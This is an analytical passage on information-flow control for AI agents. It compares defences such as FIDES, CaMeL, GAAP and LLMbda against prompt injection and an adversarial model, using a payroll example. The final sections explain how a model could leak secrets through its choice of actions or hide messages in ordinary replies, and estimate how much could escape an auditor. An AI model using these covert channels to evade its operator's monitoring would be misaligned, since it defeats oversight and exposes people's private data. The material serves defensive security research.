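No tool can correctly report, for every program, whether it leaks. Suppose Q is any program without access to secrets, and a new program runs Q and then prints the director's salary. The new program leaks exactly when Q finishes. A tool that always recognised leaks could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case.

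A real computer has finite memory, so the question can be answered in principle, but checking every possible state of the machine is infeasible. The result also doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe. It is a practical problem for agents that write and run their own code, because the operator can't examine that code in advance.

According to *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020), neither analysing a program nor monitoring it as it runs can catch every leak without raising false alarms. Practical methods therefore accept false alarms, or change what the program does instead of trying to detect leaks.

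### Blocking too much

The operator can replace noninterference with a stricter rule that a gateway can enforce on each run. For example, the gateway could refuse every message once the agent has read a salary. No message could then carry a salary, but the payroll agent could never reply to a landlord. The gateway would also block harmless messages, such as one giving the office's opening hours.

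Labels that change as a program runs are less crude, but they can also become too strict. To deal with implicit flows, the system can treat everything the program writes after a decision based on confidential data as confidential too. Sabelfeld and Myers use the term "label creep" for labels that grow stricter until the output is too confidential for its intended use. If the payroll agent read one salary at nine in the morning and kept it in memory, everything it wrote for the rest of the day would have the "pay" tag.

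Blocking can also create a new leak. Denning notes that a program could convey a number by deliberately causing that many violations, if the program's owner can read the record of aborted operations. A payroll company that sends its gateway's list of refused requests to an outside monitoring firm would have such a record. Denning mentions not recording violations, or recording them only above some limit, but notes that this makes debugging harder. Omitting violations would also conflict with the claim that the log holds every action of a listed kind. An operator would do better to keep the full log and give it a label as strict as the data the agent can read.

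### Proving it before the program runs

A compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run, can check all the paths through a program, including those that a particular run doesn't take. Denning and Denning's *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* describes a procedure that can prove that a program's public results do not depend on its confidential inputs. The procedure was simple enough to add to most compilers of the 1970s. A compiler using it would reject the four-line program before it ran, because a condition on the salary controls an assignment to a public reply.

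Checking in advance slows the program little or not at all, and the program can't signal by causing violations. But the check is conservative and rejects some safe programs. If the last line of the program set the reply back to "refused", the reply would be the same for every salary, but the compiler would still reject the program. The flow analyses of the 1980s raised so many false alarms for similar reasons.

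Denning notes that a certificate covers only the flows specified in the program. A fault in the hardware or in the programming language's implementation can add others. An operator could certify the harness and the gateway this way, since they are ordinary software. A language model's weights are not a program of this kind, and tracking labels through them requires different techniques.

### Running the program more than once

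In 2010, Devriese and Piessens, in *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution*, proposed changing how a program runs, without first deciding whether it leaks. The system runs the program once for each level of confidentiality. With two levels, it works as follows:

- The public copy receives a dummy value in place of every secret and produces all the public output.
- The confidential copy receives the real secrets, but the system discards anything it tries to send to the public.

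Public output can't depend on the secrets, because the copy that produces it never receives them. If the original program is already secure and finishes normally, its output stays the same.

Devriese and Piessens describe a script in a web-based email program that leaks a message by putting its text into an image's address, much as the leaks from Microsoft's Copilot did. Under their method, the public copy of the script still fetches the image, but the address contains a placeholder instead of the message.

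Some requests send data out and also bring back data that the confidential copy needs. The public copy makes these requests, and the confidential copy waits for the answers and reuses them. At the payroll company, a copy of the agent that cannot see salaries would decide which firms to look up, so the lookups could not reveal who earns enough. The public copy must never wait for the confidential one, because the delay could leak confidential information.

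Running everything twice takes up to twice as long, although the copies can run in parallel. In tests with a web browser's JavaScript engine, some programs finished faster because one copy could continue while the other waited for data. An agent's operator would have to pay for a second set of model calls. The security proof covers a small, deterministic programming language and measures time in program steps, so it does not cover leaks through hardware caches that the copies might share.

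Secure multi-execution also gives no evidence of what the original program was trying to do. If an adversarial model tried to send out a salary, the public would see a harmless message, and the operator might never learn of the attempt without comparing the two copies. The payroll agent couldn't do its main job under this method, because the public copy would have to judge every application from a dummy salary.

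### The proof for the seL4 kernel

The strongest practical result concerns an operating system kernel. *seL4* (Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, 2013) presents a computer-checked proof that the 8,830 lines of C code in the seL4 kernel enforce an information flow policy. The policy divides a machine into partitions and specifies which of them may send information to which. The proof assumes that all the software in the partitions is malicious, works together and knows the code of the whole system.

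The property is a variant of noninterference. If two states of the machine have the same schedule and look the same to partition A and to every partition allowed to send A information, directly or through others, they must still look the same to A after any number of steps. A may learn that other partitions have had their turn to run, since the schedule is fixed and public, but it can't learn what they contain.

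Murray and colleagues first proved this for a shorter description of the kernel. They then extended the result to the C code, using an earlier proof that the code does only what the description allows. This step is not always valid. If a specification lets a programmer choose the reference digits freely, a program that copies the secret into them satisfies the specification but leaks the secret. The team therefore removed every free choice that a partition could observe, which took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months. The earlier proof had taken around 25 person-years.

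The work uncovered channels that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. For example, the kernel deletes an object when the last reference to it disappears, so when one partition gives up a reference, the result depends on whether another partition still holds one. The team closed this channel by requiring a spare reference that nobody can delete. An audit based on a list of shared resources might have missed the channel, but the proof could not succeed until the team dealt with it.

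The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The hardware, the start-up code and about 450 lines of assembly code work correctly.
- Somebody has set up the partitions properly, and they can't communicate through outside devices.
- The machine has a single processor.
- Devices can't read or write memory directly, and only the timer can interrupt the processor.
- Communication routes between partitions stay in place while the system runs.

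The original proof also assumed that the compiler was correct, but Murray and Sewell (2013) reported work that extended the security results to the compiled kernel.

The proof did not cover timing. Partitions could still signal through shared caches, and one could overrun its turn by asking the kernel for a service just before the turn ended. The kernel could refuse such requests near the end of a turn if its designers knew the maximum time a request might take, and Klein, Andronick and colleagues report a calculation of that maximum. Murray and colleagues doubted that anyone could fully exclude timing channels on ordinary modern hardware. Time protection was a later attempt to deal with these channels.

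The operator could put the agent's software in a partition whose only permitted outlet is the gateway's partition. If the proof's assumptions hold, information can't leave the agent's partition by any other storage channel, including one that nobody has thought of. The proof therefore gives direct support, which a log can't, for the claim that nothing left except what the log holds. A partition can contain a complete Linux system, so the agent's software might need few changes.

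The model is harder to accommodate because large models usually run on graphics processors that read and write memory directly, which the proof excludes. The agent would therefore have to reach its model through the gateway. The kernel would also deliver the whole salary table to the gateway, because the policy permits any message on that route, regardless of its content.

### Deliberate exceptions

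A payroll agent that satisfied noninterference would be useless to landlords because it could not tell them anything that depended on secret salary data. Many other systems have the same problem. In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands mention a program that publishes the average of a set of secret salaries, and a password check, which reveals a little about the password even when it rejects a wrong guess. Such systems need declassification, a deliberate exception that allows some secret information to be released, and the operator has to define the limits of that exception.

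Sabelfeld and Sands sort the rules for exceptions by what information the system releases, who controls the release, where in the program it happens and when. A rule that covers only one of these can still release more than intended. For example, a shop may be allowed to reveal four digits of a customer's card number with each purchase. If an attacker can choose which four, a few purchases reveal the whole number. Landlords could exploit the payroll agent in the same way if they could choose the rents they asked about.

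A rule called delimited release makes the "what" precise. Write d(s) for the fact about the secret s that the operator agrees to release, and O(s, e) for everything the outsider observes, as in Cohen's test. The rule requires that

if d(s) = d(s′), then O(s, e) = O(s′, e).

For one landlord, d(s) is whether the salary is at least 45,000. Salaries of 61,000 and 52,000 both meet that threshold, so the landlord must see the same thing in both cases. An agent that took longer to process one salary than the other would violate this requirement, provided the analyst had included time among the observations.

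The rule also excludes programs that misuse the exception. Suppose the company permits release of the average salary, and a program overwrites every salary with the director's before calculating the average. If the director earns 90,000 in one salary table and 80,000 in another with the same true average, the rule requires the same output for both. The program prints 90,000 for the first and 80,000 for the second, so it violates the rule.

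Each observer needs a separate rule. The lookup in the company register reveals only that the tenant earns enough, which the landlord is allowed to know, so a test with the landlord's rule would permit it. Someone who watches the register's traffic is not allowed to know anything about salaries, so for that person the agent must satisfy ordinary noninterference, which the lookup violates.

Delimited release also doesn't account for how hard a calculation is. If the company permits release of an encrypted salary, the rule treats the salary itself as released, because each encrypted value corresponds to exactly one salary. Sabelfeld and Sands show that a program could then send out the unencrypted salary without breaking the rule.

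Enforcement methods can also allow exceptions. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, in *Secure Multi-Execution*, extended that technique to support declassification. The public copy of the payroll agent could then receive a yes or no on whether a salary covers the rent, but no other information about the salary.

All of this assumes that somebody can write down d. If nobody can, an operator can still let the model choose the reply and make a promise about everything else. Write r(s, e) for the reply, and count the model's random choices as part of e. The promise is that

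if r(s, e) = r(s′, e), then O(s, e) = O(s′, e).

If two sets of records lead to the same reply, the outsider must not be able to tell them apart. This makes precise the claim that nothing left except what the log holds. The operator may be able to establish this without understanding the model, by building the gateway so that the length, timing and destination of each message depend on nothing secret except the reply.

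## Tracking labels through a language model

A gateway can ensure that the reply is the only secret that affects a message's timing, length and destination, but it still passes on whatever the model writes in that reply. Suppose the payroll agent has read several salaries and may answer landlords in free text. The operator would want to know which salaries each sentence depends on. In an ordinary program, software can track this by following values from one variable to the next. But a language model computes each token from everything in its context, the text it currently has as input, so any word it has read may have affected any word it writes.

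The safe rule is to give the output every label in the context. This misses no flow within the context, but it can soon leave the agent unable to send anything.

### Two emails and one reply

Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a June 2026 account of labels in the company's own tools, gives an example. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered mail. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to know the figures yet, has written to Alex too. Each email's label is the set of people who may read it. Only someone who could read both emails may read a text based on both, so the reply gets the label

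{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.

The agent can't answer Marco without asking Alex, which is sensible, because the answer might contain the sales figures. If Priya had copied Marco in, the label would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could reply on its own.

The same label also stops the agent from thanking Priya, even if the message has nothing to do with Marco. Each email the agent reads can only remove readers from the label, so an agent that works through an inbox may soon be able to write only to Alex. This is label creep. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses the term "label explosion" for the end state, in which every piece of data has every label.

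One possible remedy is to handle each email in a separate conversation, or to divide the work among several agents so that none reads everything. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) tested how much dividing the work helps in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, using simulated teams of agents without running a language model. They measured the share of tool calls that introduced confidential data or ran after the agent had received some. Labels spread least when agents could pass data directly to the agent that needed it. A central coordinator picked up labels and passed them on, which added about 5 percentage points to the share in a 20-call task with four sensitive calls.

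Labels also spread less in larger teams, but the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the team's size. No arrangement stopped the spread, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that agents also need declassification.

### Hidden variables in FIDES

Another approach is to keep sensitive data out of the model's context. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a system from Microsoft that does this. FIDES labels data with who may read it and with whether it comes from a trusted source. At the payroll company, it could work like this:

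1. A tool returns the tenant's salary with the label "payroll staff only".
2. Because this label is stricter than the context's, FIDES stores the salary in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
3. The model asks a second, isolated model to compare the salary with the rent. The isolated model can't call tools, and its answer goes into another variable with the same label as the salary.
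4. The model calls the reply tool and gives the name of that variable as the message.
5. Before the call runs, ordinary code compares the variable's label with the recipient. The landlord isn't on the payroll staff, so the code refuses.

The model can ask to see what a variable contains, but the context then takes on the variable's label.

The operator needs an exception to let the reply through. A FIDES label can include how much information a value can hold. A yes or no holds at most one bit, while free text has no such limit, so a policy could release the isolated model's yes or no but never a sentence. This suits the payroll agent well, but the operator would still have to count the replies, since the answers to ten well-chosen questions can identify a salary. Costa and colleagues didn't use this feature in their tests.

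Those tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office, travel, banking and chat tasks, plus prompt injections planted in the data. The table gives the share of tasks completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack.

| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
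| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, label checks cut the ordinary agent's success rate from 84% to 42%, and hiding data in variables raised it to 50%. Using o1, a stronger model, doubled FIDES's advantage over the ordinary agent with label checks, mainly because o1 handled the variables better. Current models would probably do better than o1.

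None of the injection attacks got past the policies when the checks were on, while 152 succeeded against the ordinary agent without them. This is a strong result, but the labels were unusually good. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, and a real operator wouldn't have a list of those types. They also hid only untrusted data in variables, not confidential data, so the experiment is more informative about resisting injections than about doing useful work with confidential data.

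### What explicit secrecy leaves out

FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. Write g for the sequence of actions in one run, treated as a function of the stored data. Let d and d′ be two versions of the data that differ only in their secrets. Explicit secrecy requires that

g(d) and g(d′) look the same to an outsider.

This comparison keeps the sequence of actions fixed. It leaves out whether the agent would have acted differently if the secrets had been different.

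The payroll agent's register lookup can therefore satisfy explicit secrecy even though it reveals an approval, because the request contains the same firm name whatever the tenant earns.

Costa and colleagues accept this gap deliberately. In their view, noninterference would in effect forbid any publicly visible tool call after the agent had read a secret, and few useful agents could work under that restriction. They also leave out timing and network packet size. This is a reasonable compromise for an operator worried about an attacker's email. But it can't establish that the log holds everything that left, because an agent's choice of actions can reveal a secret that appears nowhere in the log.

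### Writing the plan first

CaMeL, also from 2025, has the model write a complete program before it sees any data. In this design, as *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) explains, a privileged model reads only the user's request and turns it into code. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text, but can't change that code. An injected instruction therefore can't change the program's steps, though it can still affect the values the program handles. Each value has a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and every tool has a policy that checks these records before the tool runs.

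The checks are reliable only if the policies and the tracking are. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies two gaps in the tracking. First, CaMeL has the same problem as Fenton's program. It raises a variable's label only on the branch that runs, so a value that stays unchanged can reveal a secret while still labeled public. Second, whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, but the ordinary code that retries failed attempts is outside the tracked program and doesn't treat the outcome as confidential. One attempt reveals about one bit, but repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret.

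CaMeL's fixed plan also makes it less useful. Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL's policy checks halve its success rate on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The developers of AgentDyn, a newer benchmark whose tasks often take unexpected turns, measured CaMeL's success rate there at zero.

In *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo alongside their own system, GAAP (Guaranteed Accounting for Agent Privacy). CaMeL generated about a million tokens, roughly 25 times as many as an unprotected agent, although the two ran on different models.

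GAAP also makes the model write a plan, but in a small language designed to be easy to analyse. The plan refers to private data by name, such as "salary", and GAAP fetches the value when the plan runs. It then follows the value's label through each step. When the plan branches on a salary, GAAP labels every step on both branches until they rejoin.

This catches the payroll agent's register lookup. The lookup is on the approval branch, so GAAP treats it as a possible disclosure of the salary to the register and asks the user for permission. If the user refuses, the plan receives an error, which GAAP also labels because a visible refusal could reveal something.

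Unlike CaMeL, GAAP lets the model see some results and then write another plan. The user must also give permission before the model sees private data, and every tool call in the next plan then carries that data's label.

GAAP stores permissions and logs each disclosure with the data item, the recipient and the time. For an operator who wants to account for outbound data, this log is much more useful than a list of destinations because it includes data that might have influenced a message without appearing in it. The log can overstate what a recipient learned, but that is safer than understating it.

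Stanley and colleagues tried seven attacks on each of 20 tasks, and GAAP blocked them all. Two defences that relied on a model's judgement each let five of the seven attacks succeed on at least some tasks. GAAP completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent on AgentDojo and 10% fewer on AgentDyn. For both of these tests, the researchers assumed that the user approved every disclosure, so the results don't show how many tasks a cautious user would have stopped. On the 20 tasks where the researchers enforced permissions, GAAP completed two fewer than the unprotected agent, and neither failure was due to a refused permission.

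Running both benchmarks cost $80.78 with GAAP and $28.25 without it, and the average task took 188 seconds instead of 28. Much of the extra cost comes from writing branches that never run. Three minutes hardly matters for a payroll reply that can wait until five o'clock, but it would be tiresome in a chat.

### A noninterference theorem for agents

Garby and colleagues wanted a guarantee that covers programs in general, including code that a model writes as it goes. They designed LLMbda, a small formal programming language in which every value has a label. The conversation with the model also has a label, which combines the labels of all messages sent so far, and any reply from the model inherits this combined label.

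A program can copy a conversation, ask something in the copy, and then discard the copy. An agent could read Priya's email in one copy and Marco's in another, and keep the main conversation free of both labels. If the agent brings an answer back, the answer keeps its label, and using it in a message to the model raises the main conversation's label. With this approach, the programmer chooses whether to isolate each step, whereas FIDES and CaMeL build isolation into their design.

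The central theorem is a form of noninterference for programs with random behaviour. Roughly, among runs that finish, changing the secrets doesn't change the probabilities of what an outsider sees. The researchers checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics. They also wrote the harness in Lean, so the theorems apply to the interpreter that calls the model. This avoids a common weakness, in which a proof covers a simplified description of the software rather than the code that runs.

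The restriction to runs that finish matters for accounting because whether a program finishes can depend on a secret. Each run may therefore reveal at least one bit about that secret. If the payroll company used a script outside LLMbda to restart the agent after every failure, those bits could add up, much as they can in CaMeL's retry code.

LLMbda also allows explicit exceptions for data from untrusted sources. The researchers proved that the confidentiality guarantee still holds when one is used. Garby and colleagues argue that in FIDES, by contrast, a reviewer can't tell from one run whether a released yes-or-no answer was an intended exception or a leak that looked like one.

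An agent built in LLMbda completed about as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off. It resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. The two failures are a reminder that proving the labels move correctly doesn't show that the policy forbids every harmful action. The test covered only banking, so it's too early to say how well such an agent would handle less predictable work.

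### Estimating which data mattered

All these systems assume that a model's reply may depend on everything the model read. Most replies probably depend strongly on only a few passages. If software could identify these passages, it could drop the labels from all the others and block far fewer harmless messages. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing fixed labels with estimates of how much information each output carries about each input.

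Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, measure this inside the model. They take a passage from the context, make small changes to the numbers that represent it, and calculate how much the probabilities of the next token move. They then treat the passage and the output as the two ends of a noisy channel, and estimate the flow as

½ log₂ det(E + τAAᵀ).

Here A describes how strongly the output responds to changes in the passage, τ is the size of those changes, and E is the identity matrix. The determinant (det) grows as the passage affects the output more strongly or in more independent ways.

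In one example, an agent screens job applicants, and one CV contains a planted instruction to recommend the applicant at a high salary. GIF attributed 82 bits of influence on the recommendation to the instruction, 27 to the employer's criteria and 16 to the remaining text. Across six open models and three benchmarks, it found nearly all the flows the researchers were looking for. Measurements on a small model also transferred to models up to 200 times larger, which would help operators whose provider doesn't share the model's weights.

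A Lean proof shows that, under certain conditions, GIF doesn't undercount the flow caused by sufficiently small changes. But the possible values of a secret usually differ by more than that. Suppose a model is almost certain to write "approved" for any salary near 61,000. Slight changes to that salary barely affect the output, so the measured flow is close to zero. But the model would write "refused" if the salary were 30,000, so the landlord still learns something about the salary from the word.

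*Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs flow into each tool call. In its test with a small open model, it removed half of the unnecessary labels, with a miss rate of 3.9% of episodes. That is a good trade for an office assistant that would otherwise interrupt its user all day. It's a poor basis for a statement about everything that left. If misses were independent, the chance of at least one in 100 episodes would be

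1 − 0.961¹⁰⁰ ≈ 98%.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which examines an agent's records after a run. It looks for source material in outgoing tool calls by comparing meanings as well as exact words, so it can recognise a paraphrased medical note. If it finds no match, it replaces the source with neutral text and assesses whether the agent would still have made the call. This step resembles Cohen's comparison of two runs and can detect a source's influence even when none of its content appears in the call.

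The researchers also built TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios based on 20 agent frameworks. NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the flows, and 92.1% of its reports were correct. Its score combining the two measures was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. The comparison is a little unfair to FIDES, which is meant to block forbidden calls rather than identify exactly which source influenced each one. NeuroTaint and the benchmark also come from the same team.

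Finding 93.5% of flows would be very valuable to someone investigating an incident, but it doesn't support a claim of completeness, because about one in 15 went undetected even on this benchmark. A higher score wouldn't solve the problem. As with content filters, it would cover only the kinds of flow that somebody had thought to test, and an adversarial model could choose others. Cai and colleagues exclude steganography, the hiding of messages in ordinary-looking content, from their tests, so even a perfect score would have left that possibility open.

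Estimates can still help a stricter system handle exceptions. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who trick a personal assistant without prompt injection, for instance by presenting a request for private data as ordinary teamwork. In one attack, the agent revealed which records were genuine by declining to delete them.

Their defence, FlowSeal, uses ordinary code to intercept every call that writes or shares data, regardless of how the assistant assesses the request. An isolated model then compares the meaning of the proposed output with that of the protected records. In their tests, this limited leaks to between 0 and 3.3% of the private items. The assistant completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. Some leaks probably remained because this comparison, unlike the interception, is not deterministic.

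### Keeping labels from one session to the next

Labels have to last as long as the data does. If the payroll agent saves a note about a salary on Monday and the label disappears overnight, on Tuesday the agent can send the note to anyone.

Girrens and Wang designed SPA for agents that reuse earlier results. SPA saves each result with its label. When a new request arrives, the planning model receives only a description of the saved result, such as "salary note for the tenant in flat 12", and writes a complete plan from that description. SPA fetches the note itself only when the plan runs, and restores the original label. It checks the whole plan before any tool acts, including steps that depend on a branch. If the plan fails this check, the request ends, and the model gets no feedback it could use to keep adjusting the plan until it passed.

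No attack succeeded against SPA on AgentDojo, and 0.2% succeeded on a version of the benchmark that spreads tasks and attacks over several requests. But the checks reduced the share of completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0% on the original benchmark, and from 62.5% to 35.3% on the multi-request version. SPA's memory was not the main cause of this drop, since the agent retrieved an available earlier result about 90% of the time when it needed one.

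Most of the loss came from rules against letting untrusted data influence important actions, such as paying an invoice that arrived by email. An operator who cares only about outbound data could relax those rules and might lose much less. Results from GAAP, which protects only confidentiality, seem to support this, although its tests used different models and permissions.

Data can also leave the agent and come back. Suppose an agent gives an airline a passport number at check-in and later downloads the booking confirmation. GAAP checks its disclosure log, finds that the airline has the passport number, and labels the confirmation accordingly. It can't do this for details the user typed into the airline's website, but it still labels the confirmation as coming from the airline and prompts the user before sharing it.

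### Labels, policies and approvals in real tools

Critics can fairly object that each of these systems leaves the hard decisions to the people who label the data, write a policy for every tool, and approve exceptions. A mistake in any of these tasks can let data out even when the software works as designed.

Microsoft's attempts to use FIDES outside the laboratory show how much work it takes. In May, Microsoft released it as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents (Microsoft, 2026). The June account describes another experimental version in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent. This agent connects to GitHub through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to tools. The server supplies the labels, marking content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted.

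These defaults are easy to apply and would block a known attack, in which a stranger opened an issue (a request for the developers) in a public repository that led an agent to post data there from a private repository. They are also coarse, since a private repository can contain text copied from a stranger. At the time of the June account, the coding agent did not support all of GitHub's tools or any servers from other companies. To add another server through Microsoft's labelling gateway, a developer has to describe each tool's results, write code that passes labels through the tool, and write or choose a policy.

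Simpler schemes need less work but give less precise answers. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) proposes a gateway that keeps one label for a whole session, with each tool marked as reading or writing confidential or ordinary data. An operator could add this to an existing gateway without changing the agent, but somebody must mark every tool by hand, which Ntousakis considers the scheme's main limitation.

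The designers usually reply that missing information should make the system stricter. Microsoft suggests assuming that everything a tool receives may appear in its result. GAAP does the same for any tool that lacks annotations describing who receives its data and what it may return. Stanley and colleagues hope that volunteers will write these annotations in a public library where anyone can check them. Strict defaults work well when a description is missing but less well when it is wrong, because the software has no basis for rejecting a "public" label.

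Microsoft warns that constant approval requests make people less vigilant, and argues that labels let the agent ask only when somebody new would gain access to data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* proposes measuring the share of important actions that an agent can safely take without asking. Its agent raised that share by planning around the policies in advance, and completed no fewer tasks. GAAP's stored permissions reduced approval requests from 3.8 to 1.5 per task over 100 related tasks, and in one extreme case from 57 to 7.

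Fewer requests should help people take each one seriously. But a saved permission can remain in effect after the reason for it is gone, and none of these figures measures how often users approve something they would regret.

### If the model is adversarial

Most of this work aims to stop an outsider who plants instructions in an email or a web page. An operator who suspects the model itself has to work out which protections depend on the model's cooperation.

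| Design | Does the guarantee survive an adversarial model? |
|---|---|
| FIDES | No. Its designers assume a trusted model, and explicit secrecy allows leaks through the choice of actions. |
| CaMeL | Only in part. The policies still apply, but the model writes the program and could exploit gaps in the tracking. |
| GAAP | Yes, for data and recipients that the user hasn't approved, if the annotations are right. |
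| LLMbda | Apparently yes, for flows that the language tracks. Timing and whether a run finishes remain open. |
| SPA | Unproven. Its designers exclude misaligned models, although the plan check doesn't rely on the model's honesty. |
| GIF, Sightline and NeuroTaint | No. They estimate influence, and a model could favour the flows they miss. |

Microsoft's sample policy for posting to a Teams channel allows a message whenever only trusted data influenced the call, even if some members of the channel aren't allowed to read the content. Costa and colleagues explain that such rules exist because a disclosure in a trusted context is presumably what the user wanted. That makes sense if the danger comes from a stranger's text, but an adversarial model could post confidential data to the channel under this policy without any such text.

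GAAP most clearly doesn't depend on a well-intentioned model, because Stanley and colleagues assume from the start that the attacker controls the model's output. A plan written without access to salaries can't contain one, and GAAP labels every later step that uses one. LLMbda's theorem also doesn't appear to require a well-intentioned model. LLMbda treats each model reply as a random choice that depends only on the current conversation. This assumption would fail if the model had learned company secrets in training, or if the provider's servers carried information from one conversation to another.

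Even GAAP offers only weak protection once the user has given permission. A permission names a data item and a recipient, such as "salary" and "landlord". If the agent needs that permission to reply "approved", an adversarial model could use it to send the exact salary instead. The company could prevent this by masking the reply, as Lampson proposed. Ordinary code would compare the salary with the required amount and return only the result, under a separate label.

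If the company wants a model to make the judgement, it can restrict the reply to one of two words and show the model only one tenant's records. The labels then establish that no other tenant's data affected the answer, but not which fact in those records the model used to choose between the words.

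## Hidden messages from a model that may be adversarial

An agent that writes letters has much more choice than one that can only reply "approved" or "refused", because it can word the same decision in many acceptable ways. An adversarial model could choose its wording based on a secret, and a reader who knew what to look for could recover that secret from an ordinary-looking letter. This is steganography, which hides the existence of a message, whereas encryption hides only its content.

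Theorists have mostly concluded that no reader of the log, however careful, could notice a hidden message, but this conclusion depends on conditions that an operator can partly remove.

### A warden who reads every message

In 1984, Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories published the prisoners' problem, in which two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden carries their messages but insists on reading them all, so they have to hide their plan in messages that look innocent.

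*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) explains that the problem of hidden messages arose in systems for verifying a ban on nuclear tests. The host of the communication channel wanted to check that each message contained only the agreed data, and the receiver wanted messages that the host could not forge. The host could decrypt each message and compare the contents with what it expected.

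Simmons showed that this check could succeed every time and still miss a hidden message. If an agreed message had more than one valid encrypted form, the sender could pass information by choosing among them, even though the decrypted text contained nothing extra. Under reasonable conditions, detecting this would be as hard as breaking the cipher. An operator with a complete log of permitted replies is in much the same position as the host.

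### Measuring the difference from ordinary messages

In 1998, Christian Cachin proposed judging a hiding method by how far it changes the overall pattern of messages. Write P(x) for the probability of message x in ordinary communication and Q(x) for its probability when the sender is also hiding something. The measure is the relative entropy

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)].

If the two patterns are identical, D is zero, and no test can do better than guessing, however much computing power the warden has.

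Suppose an honest payroll agent approves half of all borderline applications, and hiding messages would raise this to 60%. D is then about 0.03 bits per reply. If the replies are independent, D adds up across them, so the warden gains evidence by watching more of them. A warden who accepts a 1% risk of accusing an honest agent would catch the agent hiding messages only about 30% of the time after 100 borderline replies, but almost always after 1,000. If the hidden messages left the pattern of replies unchanged, even a million replies would not help the warden detect them.

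This calculation assumes that the warden knows the ordinary pattern. A warden checking a prisoner's letters might learn it from other letters. The operator of a model that may be adversarial usually has no trusted copy to compare it with, and the earlier replies in the log came from the same model, so they may contain hidden messages too.

### Hiding from any efficient observer

Cachin's standard is strict because it allows the warden unlimited computing power. In 2002, Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, in *Provably Secure Steganography*, asked what a sender could hide from a warden limited to calculations that finish in a practical amount of time. This warden knows the hiding method, can study as many ordinary messages as time allows, and can choose what the sender hides. The warden lacks only the secret key that the sender and receiver share.

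The warden's success is the difference

| Pr(alarm if the sender hides a message) − Pr(alarm if not) |.

A method is secure if this difference becomes negligible for every efficient warden as the key gets longer. Hopper and colleagues proved that secure methods exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but modern cryptography relies on them.

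The 2009 journal version, by Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, proves the converse too, so secure steganography exists if and only if one-way functions do. If efficient wardens could defeat every hiding method, ordinary encryption would also be at serious risk. The 1993 guide to covert channel analysis had recommended slowing such channels down and auditing their use, and Hopper and colleagues begin the journal version by asking whether an auditor could detect that use.

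Under the theorem's assumptions, an auditor who reads every message should expect to find nothing suspicious whether or not the sender hid something, so finding nothing is almost no evidence either way. The theorem itself is also almost no evidence that any particular model is hiding messages.

The proofs also require the sender to be able to draw fresh examples of ordinary messages on demand. Hopper and colleagues call this the weakest point of their methods, because a human sender may not be able to produce independent examples, and a real warden could exploit that. Software that controls a language model comes closer to meeting the requirement, since it can request many replies to the same prompt. The model itself has less control if trusted software samples each token, because it would have to hide messages in the probabilities it gives that software.

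### What the sender needs

The first requirement for a hidden message is a receiver that sees the output. An operator can remove many possible receivers by keeping drafts inside the company and sending out only what the job requires, but a landlord, for example, still has to get a reply. The receiver may also be another copy of the model reading a shared file, or the same agent reading its own saved notes the next day. Separate storage and an empty memory for each task would close those routes, but the agent would have to repeat work.

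The sender and receiver usually also need a shared secret. Copies of one model may already have one because they have the same weights, and an outside accomplice who can write to the agent may be able to supply one. Removing the secret doesn't rule out hidden messages. Von Ahn and Hopper's *Public-Key Steganography* shows that two parties who have never met or exchanged a secret can still hide messages from a warden with limited computing power. They can't do so against a warden with unlimited computing power, but no company's security team has that.

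There must also be enough variety in the permitted output. Hopper and colleagues measure this by minimum entropy, which depends on the most likely message:

H = log₂ (1 / p),

where p is that message's probability. Two equally likely replies give 1 bit. If one reply has a probability of 99%, H is only about 0.015 bits.

This lowers the amount that the payroll agent can hide without risk. A hundred replies can carry 100 bits, but suppose 90 of the applications are clear-cut and the operator checks them against the salary records. A wrong answer in any of those would stand out, so the agent can safely hide at most 10 bits, using the ten borderline cases, which is still enough for one salary. The company could reduce this further by writing clearer rules for borderline cases.

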